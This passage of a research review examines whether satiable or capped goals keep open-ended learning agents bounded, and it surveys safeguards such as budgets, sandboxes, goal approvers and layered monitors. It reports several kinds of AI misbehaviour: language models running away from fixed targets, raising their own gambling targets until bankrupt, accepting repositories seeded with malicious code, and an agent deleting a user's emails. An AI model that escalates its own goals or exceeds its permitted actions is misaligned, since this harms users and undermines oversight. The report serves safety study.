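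Another fair objection is that most of the systems in this line of research have never left a simulator. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues described the leading open-ended systems as confined to narrow, simulated environments. If POET generates an impossible obstacle course, only a simulated walker falls over. AdA's month-long horizon also suggests that such systems stop producing anything new well before they become dangerous. The objection has weakened since language models began both setting the tasks and attempting them. Absolute Zero's output is a general-purpose model that anyone can download, and SEAgent learns to operate ordinary software. Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used and base their case on partial versions.

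Others object that too much caution would delay useful science, or that constraints strict enough to work would defeat the purpose of open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want only an analysis of the risks before large-scale deployment, not broad limits on development. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they ask for the risks to be addressed before further development. This demand is much stricter, because it would hold back experiments in simulators as well as products.

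They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third, but they offer this as a principle and do not derive it from the definition. Their example is OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows a trade-off in one fast-growing project but does not establish that every project faces one.

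Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. One model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7% of the time. One simple remedy they tried, an instruction to assess each project's safety first, raised its refusal rate to 69%. The model still accepted almost a third of the projects, and the test included no harmless ones, so it didn't measure how many of those the model would now refuse.

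## What rising targets do to goals designed to be satiable

A modest goal limits an agent only if the goal stays fixed. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is one way to build a modest goal. It rewards an agent for bringing some quantity to a set-point, but not for going beyond it. Its reward formula is simple enough that we can work out what changes when the set-point rises.

### Reward as a fall in drive

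Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out the formula in 2014, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They begin with the variables that an animal's body regulates, and define *drive* as the overall distance of these variables from their set-points:

*D* = (Σ<sub>i</sub> |*h*<sub>i</sub>\* − *h*<sub>i</sub>|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>.

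Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the current level of variable *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub>\* is its set-point, and *m* and *n* control how fast drive grows as the variables move away. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

With a single variable, setting *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 makes drive the square of the gap. Keramati and Gutkin favour the range that includes these values because it reproduces familiar animal behaviour, such as food being worth more to a hungrier animal. Later work, including *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, uses the same kind of reward with neural networks.

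Suppose the throwing robot regulates its reach, the distance it can throw reliably. It starts at 5 metres and the set-point is 10.

| Reach (m) | Drive | Reward for the last metre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | |
| 6 | 16 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 |

The robot receives a total reward of 25 for climbing to 10 metres, which equals its entire initial drive. Climbing an eleventh metre would give it a reward of −1. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated thirsty animals likewise press a key for water until they reach the set-point, then stop because more water would be a punishment.

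Satiable goals attract some safety researchers as a way to avoid the problem illustrated by the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI system keeps making paperclips at the expense of everything else because one more always counts as an improvement. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) quotes Roland Pihlakas's argument that homeostatic goals, which have an optimal zone, lower the stakes of each objective and weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) turned the idea into tests for AI agents in small grid worlds. The tests check for failures such as maximising a homeostatic objective without limit.

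Even with a fixed set-point, an agent that has reached it may still act to stay there. Rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after a warning signal learn to raise their body temperature before the alcohol lowers it. Keramati and Gutkin's model learns the same response, because preventing a deviation is as good as correcting one. A capable agent that expected many disturbances could therefore do a lot even while its goal was met.

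Second, the agent has to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its drive. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, an animal judges food by taste before digesting it, so saccharine is rewarding although it supplies no energy. An agent that makes this mistake can keep collecting reward without getting closer to its set-point.

### A set-point that rises after each success

The calculation below is this report's own extension of Keramati and Gutkin's formula. It adds a rule that the set-point of the robot above can rise by 1 metre each time the robot reaches it. It assumes that the robot can gain 1 metre with each step of practice, up to its physical limit of 30 metres, and that practice carries no penalty.

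Raising the set-point from 10 to 11 creates a new gap and increases the drive from 0 to 1. The designer has to decide whether this increase counts in the reward. If it does not, the robot loses nothing by raising the set-point and earns 1 for closing the gap. If it does, the robot loses 1 when the set-point goes up and earns it back when its reach increases to match.

| Set-point (m) | Reach afterwards (m) | Total reward if raises are free | Total reward if raises are charged |
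|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 11 | 26 | 25 |
| 12 | 12 | 27 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 31 | 30 | 45 | 24 |

If raising the target carries no penalty, each cycle adds 1 more reward, and a robot with no physical limit could keep earning reward forever. Penalizing each raise cancels those gains, so the total stays at 25 however far the robot climbs. This agrees with a general result in Keramati and Gutkin's paper that when an agent values present and future rewards equally, its total reward depends only on where its internal state starts and ends. The loss from leaving the set-point cancels the gain from returning to it.

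Most reinforcement learning agents *discount*, meaning that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A robot that can choose whether to raise a charged set-point would lose 1 now and gain 0.9 a step later, for a net loss of 0.1, so it has no reason to raise its target. Harder targets are even less attractive, because if the next metre took ten steps of practice, the loss would be about 0.65.

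If the set-point instead rises automatically by one step after each success, the robot can prevent the next raise only by never succeeding.

| | Raises are free | Raises are charged |
|---|---|---|
| Robot chooses whether to raise, then closes the gap | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Robot closes a gap, then the set-point rises automatically | +1 | +0.1 |

In the bottom right cell, the robot gets a reward of 1 as soon as it closes the gap, and the next penalty comes a step later, when it is discounted to 0.9. The robot therefore keeps climbing for a net reward of 0.1 per cycle. Penalizing raises removes an agent's reason to raise its own target, but the agent will still chase a target that an outside rule keeps raising. A small penalty for practice, say 0.2 per metre, would stop the climb in this case but not when raises carry no penalty.

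If the robot can also choose the size of a free raise, it does best with a very large one. Climbing from 10 to 30 metres earns a reward of 20 if the robot raises its set-point 1 metre at a time, but 400 if it raises it to 30 at once, because the drive is the square of the gap. Raising the set-point to 50, which the robot can never reach, earns 1,200, because the same climb shrinks the gap from 40 to 20 and the drive from 1,600 to 400. Free raises can therefore reward an agent for adopting impossible goals.

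Whether a homeostatic goal stays bounded therefore depends on the accounting as well as on the set-point. An inspector could easily miss this, because after the first climb the robot with small free raises never has more than 1 unit of reward within reach. Its motivation always looks weak, even as its total activity keeps growing. A robot with a fixed set-point of 30 would earn 49 for its first metre alone, yet both robots end up throwing 30 metres.

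The systems in earlier sections don't use this formula, but most resemble the version in which raising the target carries no penalty. Goal GAN's robot loses no reward when its next goal is harder, and Absolute Zero's model is rewarded for setting itself hard problems. The simulated agents of Dubey and colleagues are an exception, since a higher aspiration lowers their reward at every step.

### Aiming at a level instead of a maximum

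A set-point is one way to give an agent a level to aim for. The economist Herbert Simon described another in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people rarely find the best option and instead search until they find one that is good enough. He later called this *satisficing*. A satisficing AI agent would accept any plan whose expected result meets a threshold.

However, the threshold sets no upper limit. If the throwing robot has to throw at least 10 metres, a 30-metre throw is as acceptable as a 10-metre one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer could even meet its threshold by building a maximiser to do the work, and that its goal gives it no reason not to.

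*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver, 2024) describes an algorithm for *aspiration-based* policies, which try to hit a set level on average, neither above nor below it. A user specifies a range for the expected totals of one or more measures. At each step, the agent picks actions that keep the expected totals in that range and sets an aspiration for the next step that it can still meet.

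Many different policies usually satisfy the same aspiration. If the robot has to average 10 metres, it can throw 10 metres every time, or throw 5 metres 80% of the time and 30 metres the other 20%. The algorithm can choose the more cautious policy, which a maximiser can't do unless that policy happens to score best.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead have a robot try to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have. The robot has no target level for this ability. It maximises *softly*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to (−*Q*)<sup>−β</sup>, where *Q* is the action's estimated value (always negative here) and β sets how strongly the robot favours the best action. If three actions have values of −1, −2 and −4 and β is 2, the robot picks them about 76%, 19% and 5% of the time.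 Heitzig and Potham keep β finite to avoid the risks of over-optimisation.

The table shows what each design does when the robot can throw 5, 10 or 30 metres.

| Design | Level of 10 m | Level raised to 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Throws 30 | Throws 30 |
| Satisficer | Throws 10 or 30 | Throws 30 |
| Set-point | Throws 10 | Throws 30 |
| Aspiration-based | Averages 10 | Throws 30 |
| Soft maximiser | Mostly throws 30 | Mostly throws 30 |

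Once the level reaches the most the robot can do, the three designs that aim for a level behave exactly like a maximiser. How much they protect therefore depends on who sets the level and what can change it.

In Dima and colleagues' algorithm, the user sets the target, and the agent only works out how to meet it. Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's set-points as parameters already set by evolution. Simon's theory of satisficing, by contrast, allowed targets to change from the beginning. He suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

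Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that designers can fix such levels permanently in a generally intelligent agent. Animals' drives change with age, injury, circumstances and learning, and he expects the same of an artificial agent that learns throughout its life. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could then fade away over time, or the agent could choose to discard them. He argues by analogy and offers no experiment. The argument applies most clearly to agents that keep learning after deployment, since an agent that doesn't learn can change its set-point only if a designer has given it a way to.

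### Asking language models to hold a target

A fixed target doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour either, because the agent may not keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep to a target over many steps.

In the simplest task, the model has to keep one number at a target while random changes push it up or down. At each step, the model sees the current state and a reward, and replies with an amount to add. The reward falls when the number is too high or too low. A second version has two numbers, each with its own target, and changing one has no effect on the other. Each model did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run.

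Both models largely succeeded with one target. With two targets, they often behaved correctly for a while and then pushed one number further and further above its target. The table shows how the second number changed in three of GPT-4o mini's trials.

| Trial | Before the change | What the model then did | Distance above target at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Waited for an overshoot of 48 to come down, and got it to 31 | Added 5 at a time from step 67 | 131 |
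| 4 | Was 1 above target at step 41 | Added 3 or 4 at a time from step 42 | 227 |
| 6 | Was already 301 above target at step 30 | Added 15, then 20, then 25, and so on up to 325 | 10,978 |

The text was still far shorter than the models could handle, so they were not simply running out of room to remember their instructions. In trial 6, GPT-4o mini also kept the first number within 10 of its target in every step the paper prints, while it added hundreds to the other.

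Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. One is that the models fall back on maximising, a habit they may have picked up in training. Another is that they increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent replies. The sequence 15, 20, 25 in trial 6 fits the second explanation well, because a model would continue a list that way. Copying could also explain why the models usually did not recover, since each bad reply becomes another example to copy. Showing the model only the current state at each step, without its earlier replies, could separate the explanations. If copying is the cause, most of the runaway behaviour should disappear.

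*BioBlue* illustrates the kinds of failure but gives no failure rates or total scores. It reports that both models showed runaway behaviour on one of the two numbers, but the printed examples of this all come from GPT-4o mini. The printed example from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a milder problem, in which the model only added 0 or 7 and stayed within 15 of both targets. Another version of the abstract leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one objective.

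The trials reported by Pihlakas and colleagues show that stating a satiable goal in the instructions is not enough to make a model's behaviour satiable. They cover only these two models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. They also don't show target escalation, because the targets were fixed and nobody asked the models to choose their own.

### Language models that choose their own stopping point

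*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025; NeurIPS 2026) comes closer to the question of rising targets. It tests six language models on gambling games. In one game, a model starts with $100 and in each round either stops or picks one of three gambles. All three lose money on average, so the model maximizes its expected money by stopping at once.

Some prompts told the model to set itself a target and base its decisions on it. A target like "$150, then stop" is a satiable goal. Lee and colleagues counted how often a model went bankrupt and how often it raised its target during play. Each figure below covers 800 games.

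| Model | Bankrupt, no goal prompt | Bankrupt, goal prompt | Raised target, no goal prompt | Raised target, goal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | 2.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | 15.8% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | 30.6% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7.0% | 10.8% | 0% | 20.0% |
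| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 10.6% | 10.9% | 0% | 35.2% |

The goal prompt roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate on average across the six models. An instruction to maximise reward did not have this effect in this game. Some models appear to raise a target without the goal prompt because the count includes goals that Lee and colleagues inferred. If the count includes only goals the models stated outright, the rate of raising targets is about zero without the prompt and between 25% and 37% with it.

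Raising the target makes a gambler more likely to go broke. In a game that loses money on average, a player who starts with $100 and plays until reaching $150 or going broke will succeed at most two times in three. If the player raises the target by half after each success, the chance of reaching two targets in a row is at most 44%, and of reaching five in a row at most 13%. A player who always raises the target is certain to go broke eventually, while one who stops at a fixed target has a chance of leaving with a profit.

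The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra bankruptcy came from raising targets. Any target above $100 gives a model a reason to start gambling, even if the target never moves. Gemma 2 raised its target in about a third of its games with the goal prompt but went bankrupt no more often than without the prompt. The count of raises also includes those made after a loss, while the throwing robot's kind of target escalation covers only raises after a success. The goal prompts also showed the model its previous target in every round, which may have encouraged it to reconsider.

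None of the four prompts in this game gave the model a target chosen by someone else, so the results can't separate the effect of choosing a target from the effect of having one.

Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments isolated the freedom to revise a choice, though the choice was the size of a bet rather than a target. On a slot machine, Llama 3.1 went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet size, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. A similar experiment that let some models revise their targets and held others to their first choice would show whether models treat a goal they set themselves as a stopping point.

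## Limits placed on the goal generator

An agent whose set-point rises without penalty can keep working for as long as it keeps succeeding. To keep such an agent bounded, a designer has to limit the goal generator, which picks the next target. The designer can set which goals the generator may choose, how fast they may get harder, who approves them, what resources the agent may use to pursue them, or when training ends. Several of these limits are still only proposals.

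### Goals that serve a purpose

A robot that follows its own curiosity can spend much of its practice on skills nobody needs. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose giving such robots a *purpose*, a description of what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid. The description isn't tied to one place or set of objects. Their example is "one to three fruits in a container", which means apples in a basket in one home and pears in a bag in another. The robot still forms its own goals, but each goal gets its value from the purpose or from a need the designer built in, such as keeping the battery charged.

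A purpose limits what the robot's goals are about, but it bounds them only if the user words it that way. A fourth fruit does not help achieve the purpose above. In another of their examples, the user values a basket more highly the more apples it holds, which gives the robot a reason to keep adding apples.

Baldassarre and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of user. One is satisfied once the robot can bring about a single suitable state reliably enough. The other wants the robot to master every suitable state, because they will choose a particular one later, so the robot's objective is its average competence over all of them. If it has mastered four of ten suitable arrangements and always fails at the rest, it scores 0.4. The score cannot exceed 1, so this objective is also satiable, though satisfying it takes far more practice.

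In a hypothetical example of the framework, a user asks a robot to visit people during the day. The robot also visits at night, because nothing discourages it, so the user adds a penalty of 10 for night visits. If the robot visits someone at night and also recharges, which is worth 1, its total is −9. But it would still visit at night if it expected to gain more than 10 by doing so. The framework also allows a stricter arrangement, in which the robot must fully satisfy its safety needs before any other desire can influence its behaviour.

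Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a simple version on a simulated robot arm with three cubes and two boxes. The user gives a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model picks the relevant objects from those the camera detects. The arm starts each attempt near one of them. Its reward has three equal parts:

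- one for novelty, as in ordinary curiosity-driven learning;
- one for keeping the hand within 15 centimetres of a relevant object;
- one for lifting that object at least 5 centimetres.

The researchers then tested the arm on 24 goals, including pushing the cubes and placing them in boxes. On goals that involved the chosen cube, it clearly beat two methods without a purpose. It learned to pick up the cube and place it in a box, which the other methods did not begin to learn. It did somewhat worse than they did on goals that involved the other cube.

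That is direct evidence of both the benefit and the drawback of narrowing an agent's goals, though it comes from three training runs per condition. Neither rival method earned a reward for lifting, so some of the gain may come from that reward and not from the narrower focus. The limit is also soft, since the novelty reward still applies to every object on the table.

### Subgoals that an agent may adopt without asking

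*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for self-improving language-model assistants. Each assistant has a signed stack of five goals, from top to bottom: a fixed set of safety rules, the assistant's founding mission, its owner's goal, an improvement goal drawn from experience, and the current task. A lower goal may narrow a higher one but not override it.

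If the owner sets no new goal, the assistant may adopt a subgoal of its own, provided that the subgoal

- stays within the scope of the existing goals;
- adds no permissions;
- has a measurable test of success;
- has a limit on time or budget;
- is reversible.

The table applies these conditions to the throwing robot.

| Subgoal the robot proposes | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Hit 12 metres nine times in ten, within 200 throws | None, so the robot may adopt it |
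| Throw as far as possible | No test of success and no limit |
| Hit 25 metres within 200 throws, using the neighbour's field | Needs a new permission |
| Hit 12 metres within 200 throws, after cutting off the arm's safety stop | Not reversible |

The conditions bound each subgoal separately, so they don't bound the series. Once the robot can hit 12 metres, it may propose 14 metres within another 200 throws, then 16, and each proposal meets the conditions. To protect a footpath 20 metres away, the owner would have to set a maximum distance higher in the stack, where the robot's own subgoals can't override it.

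Yang adds limits for idle periods, when the assistant may only do things like replaying failed tasks, testing itself and tidying its memory. Its default aim in those periods is to get better at its founding mission without exceeding its budget or an approved ceiling on its capabilities. Getting better has no natural end, so the ceiling has to stop the improvement. To check that the assistant stays within the ceiling, somebody would have to measure its capabilities, which is much harder than checking a list of permissions.

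Another rule gives an agent created by other agents only the permissions that both its parents have and the owner has approved. If one parent can read files and send email, and the other can read files and run code, their offspring can at most read files. This partly answers Armstrong's worry that an agent with a modest goal could build a maximiser to do its work. The maximiser would have no powers that its maker lacked, though it could still use those powers without restraint.

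Yang presents this as a design and reports no implementation, so nobody yet knows how often the conditions would block an assistant's useful subgoals.

### Slowing the climb

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting the pace of change instead of the goals. Under a *complexity budget* or *novelty budget*, each new artefact may differ from the last by only a limited amount, which gives people time to understand and check it. They also suggest keeping exploration within a small distance, ε, of behaviour known to be safe. They propose both ideas as research directions, without experiments.

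A budget slows the growth of the throwing robot's reach but doesn't limit how far it eventually throws. Suppose inspectors approve the robot when its reach is 15 metres, with a footpath at 20. Under the 10–90 rule, its reach grows by 2 metres a round and passes the path in the third round. With a budget of half a metre per round, it passes the path in the eleventh. The inspectors have nearly four times as long to come back, but the robot still reaches 30 metres in the end.

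Requiring the robot to stay close to known safe behaviour has the same weakness if each success is added to the list of safe behaviour, because the permitted zone then expands as the robot throws farther. If the list is fixed, its longest throw is 15 metres and ε is 1 metre, the robot can never throw past 16 metres. Whether the list is fixed therefore matters more than the size of ε.

A small change can also be dangerous, as when a throw goes from 19.5 to 20.5 metres and crosses a safety limit. Sheth and colleagues therefore say that a measure of novelty would also have to reflect how close a behaviour is to such a limit. They suggest that a language model could estimate this where no formula can capture it.

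The algorithm that Akkaya and colleagues used for their robot hand comes closest, in this line of research, to a tested limit on how fast training gets harder. It widened the range of simulated physics only in fixed steps, but set no limit on the final width.

### Curricula with a safety guarantee

A generator can also raise the difficulty to make an agent safer. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a generative model that produces a sequence of training scenarios meant to improve a statistical guarantee about the agent's safety. Constraints on the model's compressed representation of possible scenarios guide which ones it generates next.

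A guarantee of this kind usually takes the form "with 95% confidence, the agent fails in at most 5% of scenarios". The simplest way to get one is to run enough independent tests without a failure. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of passing *n* tests without a failure would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A bound of 1% takes 299 tests without a failure.

The guarantee covers only scenarios like the tested ones. If the throwing robot's targets move from 7 metres to 9, the earlier tests provide little evidence about the new throws. Repeating the 5% check after each round would add 59 test throws to every 100 practice throws. The 1% check would need about three times as many test throws as practice throws, so a fast-rising target would take a lot of testing to certify even when it is harmless.

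### Who approves the next goal

How much control people get from approving goals depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), people with no special training pick which of two states a robot has already reached is closer to the final goal. A network learns from these answers to estimate each state's distance to the goal, *f*. The robot picks a state to return to with probability proportional to exp(−α*f*), then explores at random from there.

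If three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, then with α = 1 the robot returns to them about 70%, 26% and 4% of the time. With α = 0, it ignores the human answers and picks each state a third of the time.

People's answers affect only where the robot explores. The robot learns to reach states by replaying its own experience, treating the states it actually reached as the goals. If people give wrong answers or none, exploration slows, but the robot can still learn the best way to each goal. Torne and colleagues designed it this way so that careless feedback wouldn't corrupt the policy. They collected answers from more than a hundred people over the internet.

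The same separation is a drawback for anyone who wants a veto. 4% of the time, the robot still visits the state that people ranked last, and it learns to reach whatever it visits. People can therefore use this method to steer the robot toward a goal but not to forbid one. Exploration stops once the robot reliably reaches the final goal, which a person supplies.

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system in which the user approves a description of the robot's purpose before the robot starts to act. The user states the purpose, and a language model rewrites it and asks questions until the user confirms the description is right. A second model call splits the purpose into *missions*, each an end state. A third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that should fall to zero only when the mission is complete. For a red apple that belongs on the right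 half of a table, the drive is max(0, 0.5 − *x*), where *x* is the apple's position from left to right.

The system was tested with 15 vague requests for each of three tasks. Dialogue with the user brought the task descriptions much closer to an ideal description written by hand. It took an average of 3 rounds of questions when the user also supplied a picture and 4.5 when they didn't, with some cases taking up to 11. A user can still approve a written goal and get code for a different one. For the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases even after the user had confirmed the description.

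Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when a purpose was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. They suggest treating such disagreement as a signal to ask more questions.

Each of the four published drives for arranging apples can reach zero, but they can't all do so at once. Two reach zero when the red apple is on the right and the green one is on the left. Of the other two, one reaches zero only while the hand is holding the red apple, and the other only while it is holding the green one. The hand can't hold both apples once they are on opposite sides, so at least one drive stays above zero after the job is done. Whether the robot would then keep picking up apples depends on how its control system treats completed missions. In a separate test, the robot put a cylinder in a box in three or four steps, close to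 the minimum, but the test measured how quickly it finished, not whether it then stopped.

Approval also has to last. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied soon lost its user's feedback because it never saved it.

### Models as approvers

No human reviewer can keep up with a system that proposes thousands of goals a day. Sheth and colleagues suggest layered oversight, where automatic monitors that use little compute screen every goal and pass doubtful ones to more careful monitors. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 goals, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful goals and 5% of the rest. A person then reads about 59 goals instead of 1,000, and the monitor misses one harmful goal.

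Language models are the obvious candidates for monitors because they already judge which tasks are interesting in OMNI, but two studies give reasons for caution. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), people set themselves tasks that reflected their personal values and ways of thinking, but a language model did not, even when its prompt described a particular person's values. The model's tasks also leaned toward abstract activities over social or physical ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models differed in how they chose goals and that none explored as wide a range as people did.

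Both studies tested how models choose goals, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models judge goals proposed by something else, which may be easier. But a model with a narrow sense of what people want could reject good goals as well as approve bad ones. The second paper also describes Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association had to suspend after it began suggesting weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. The same suggestion might have been harmless in another setting, and a monitor that knew nothing about the users could easily have approved it.

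### Budgets and sandboxes

A cap on resources works whatever the agent's goals are. In Yang's design, a separate layer of software limits the agent's computing time, storage, network use and spending, and the agent can't change those limits. If a rule is missing or a credential has expired, the layer refuses the action. When the agent runs out of budget, it returns a report and a saved state, and the owner decides whether it continues.

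Earlier systems had cruder limits. LMA3's goals had to fit within 25 steps, and Voyager's runs ended when its prompting rounds ran out. Such limits hold only until somebody raises them, and people are tempted to do that when the agent is doing well.

Limits can also end a search before it succeeds. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. With a budget of half a million iterations, the search would have stopped before finding the method, wasting the money, and nobody could have known this in advance.

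A computing budget does little to prevent harm that takes little computing to cause. Deleting an inbox takes almost none, so a tight cap would not have stopped the OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails. Restricting the agent's surroundings helps more in such cases. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping consequential actions inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, until oversight methods improve. The agent's mistakes then stay in the sandbox, as long as the isolation holds. The drawback is that the agent can't learn what the sandbox leaves out, which matters most for agents that people eventually want to use outside it.

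### Rules for when to stop

The limits above leave open what should happen when an agent has learned enough. Training could end when learning progress falls to near zero, or when regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, falls to near zero. It could also end as soon as the agent meets a standard that people have chosen, which is the rule the first kind of user in the purpose framework follows. The table applies the three rules to the throwing robot, whose user needs it to hit 10 metres.

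| Training ends when | The robot stops at | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress is near zero | 30 m, after round 13 | Noise can look like progress, and a stall can look like the end |
| Regret is near zero | 30 m, after round 13 | Someone has to know the best possible score |
| The robot reliably hits 10 m | 11 m, after round 3 | Someone has to know what is enough |

The first two rules stop the robot at the limit of its ability. They prevent wasted practice, but by then the target has risen as far as it can. Only the third rule caps the target below that limit, so it alone applies the idea of a satiable goal.

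Noise is the more serious problem for safety because it can keep training going indefinitely. In the SAGG-RIAC example, gusts alone produced an average interest of about 0.09, so training would usually continue under a rule that ends it when interest is below 0.05. The longer window of 200 throws lowered the average to about 0.03, so the same rule would usually end training.

A stopping rule based on regret has a similar problem. In the corridor with the hidden exit, even the best policy has a worst-case regret of 0.10, so a rule that requires regret near zero would never end training. The common estimate of regret, based on the agent's best past score, could instead end training too early, because it gives a regret of zero for levels the agent has never solved.

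Training also ends too early when an agent stalls. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that agents can stop improving because their networks become unstable, and both rules would treat this the same as mastery. Stopping early leaves the agent less capable than it could have been, but still bounded.

R-Zero needed a different stopping signal because its challenger was designed to hold the solver's success rate near the target. That rate therefore did not show when the model began to get worse in the fourth round. A stopping rule based on a separate set of test questions would have ended training after the third round.

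### What a cap gives up

The main objection to all these limits is that they remove the benefit of a goal generator, which designers would hardly need if they could list every useful goal beforehand. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that open-ended learning is useful even in robots whose tasks are assigned by people, because it lets them acquire abilities that nobody anticipated at design time. Those abilities help when instructions are incomplete or the surroundings change.

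POET provides evidence for the objection. A detour through a course with stumps raised its flat-ground walker's score by 40 points. Keeping the walker on flat ground would have seemed a sensible cap if the aim was for it to walk there, but it would have prevented that gain.

Other results favour limiting the goal generator. SAGG-RIAC did worse than random movement when its goal space was far too large. In Cartoni and colleagues' experiment, the arm learned skills with the narrower focus that it did not learn through unfocused exploration, though it did somewhat worse with the other cube.

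These results suggest that limiting the subject of an agent's goals does little harm to learning if people know roughly what they want, and may even help. Limiting difficulty does more harm when hard practice teaches something that easy practice doesn't. A designer could allow hard goals in training and cap only the goals the agent may pursue once deployed. The agent would still benefit from training on the stumps, but it would have abilities beyond its cap. The evidence comes from a handful of simulated robots, and none of these experiments measured safety.

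### Capped goals, uncapped means

A limit on goals also doesn't restrict how the agent reaches them. A robot limited to throws of 10 metres can still throw a ball through a window 8 metres away. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites results from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards there while breaking the safety limits, even though the goals were harmless.

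The usual remedy is to also limit how the agent pursues its goals, by giving unsafe events a cost and keeping the total cost below a threshold. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) argues that a limit on the discounted total doesn't keep the agent safe at every step. If each step of delay multiplies a cost by 0.99, an accident 300 steps away counts for only about 5% of its full cost. The paper's method trains a separate safety policy based on the worst outcomes instead of the average. A throw that hits someone 2 times in 100 has a low average cost but a high cost in the worst 2% of outcomes.

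Yang's ban on new permissions also limits the means an agent can use, since it can't use a tool it has no access to. The ban doesn't help when the harmful method uses a permission the agent already has, as in the window example.

According to *Physical AI*, policies trained with constraints may still propose unsafe actions, and a plan that was valid when checked can become invalid while the robot carries it out. For example, someone may walk onto the field after the robot has chosen a permitted target, so the robot also needs a check at the moment of the throw.
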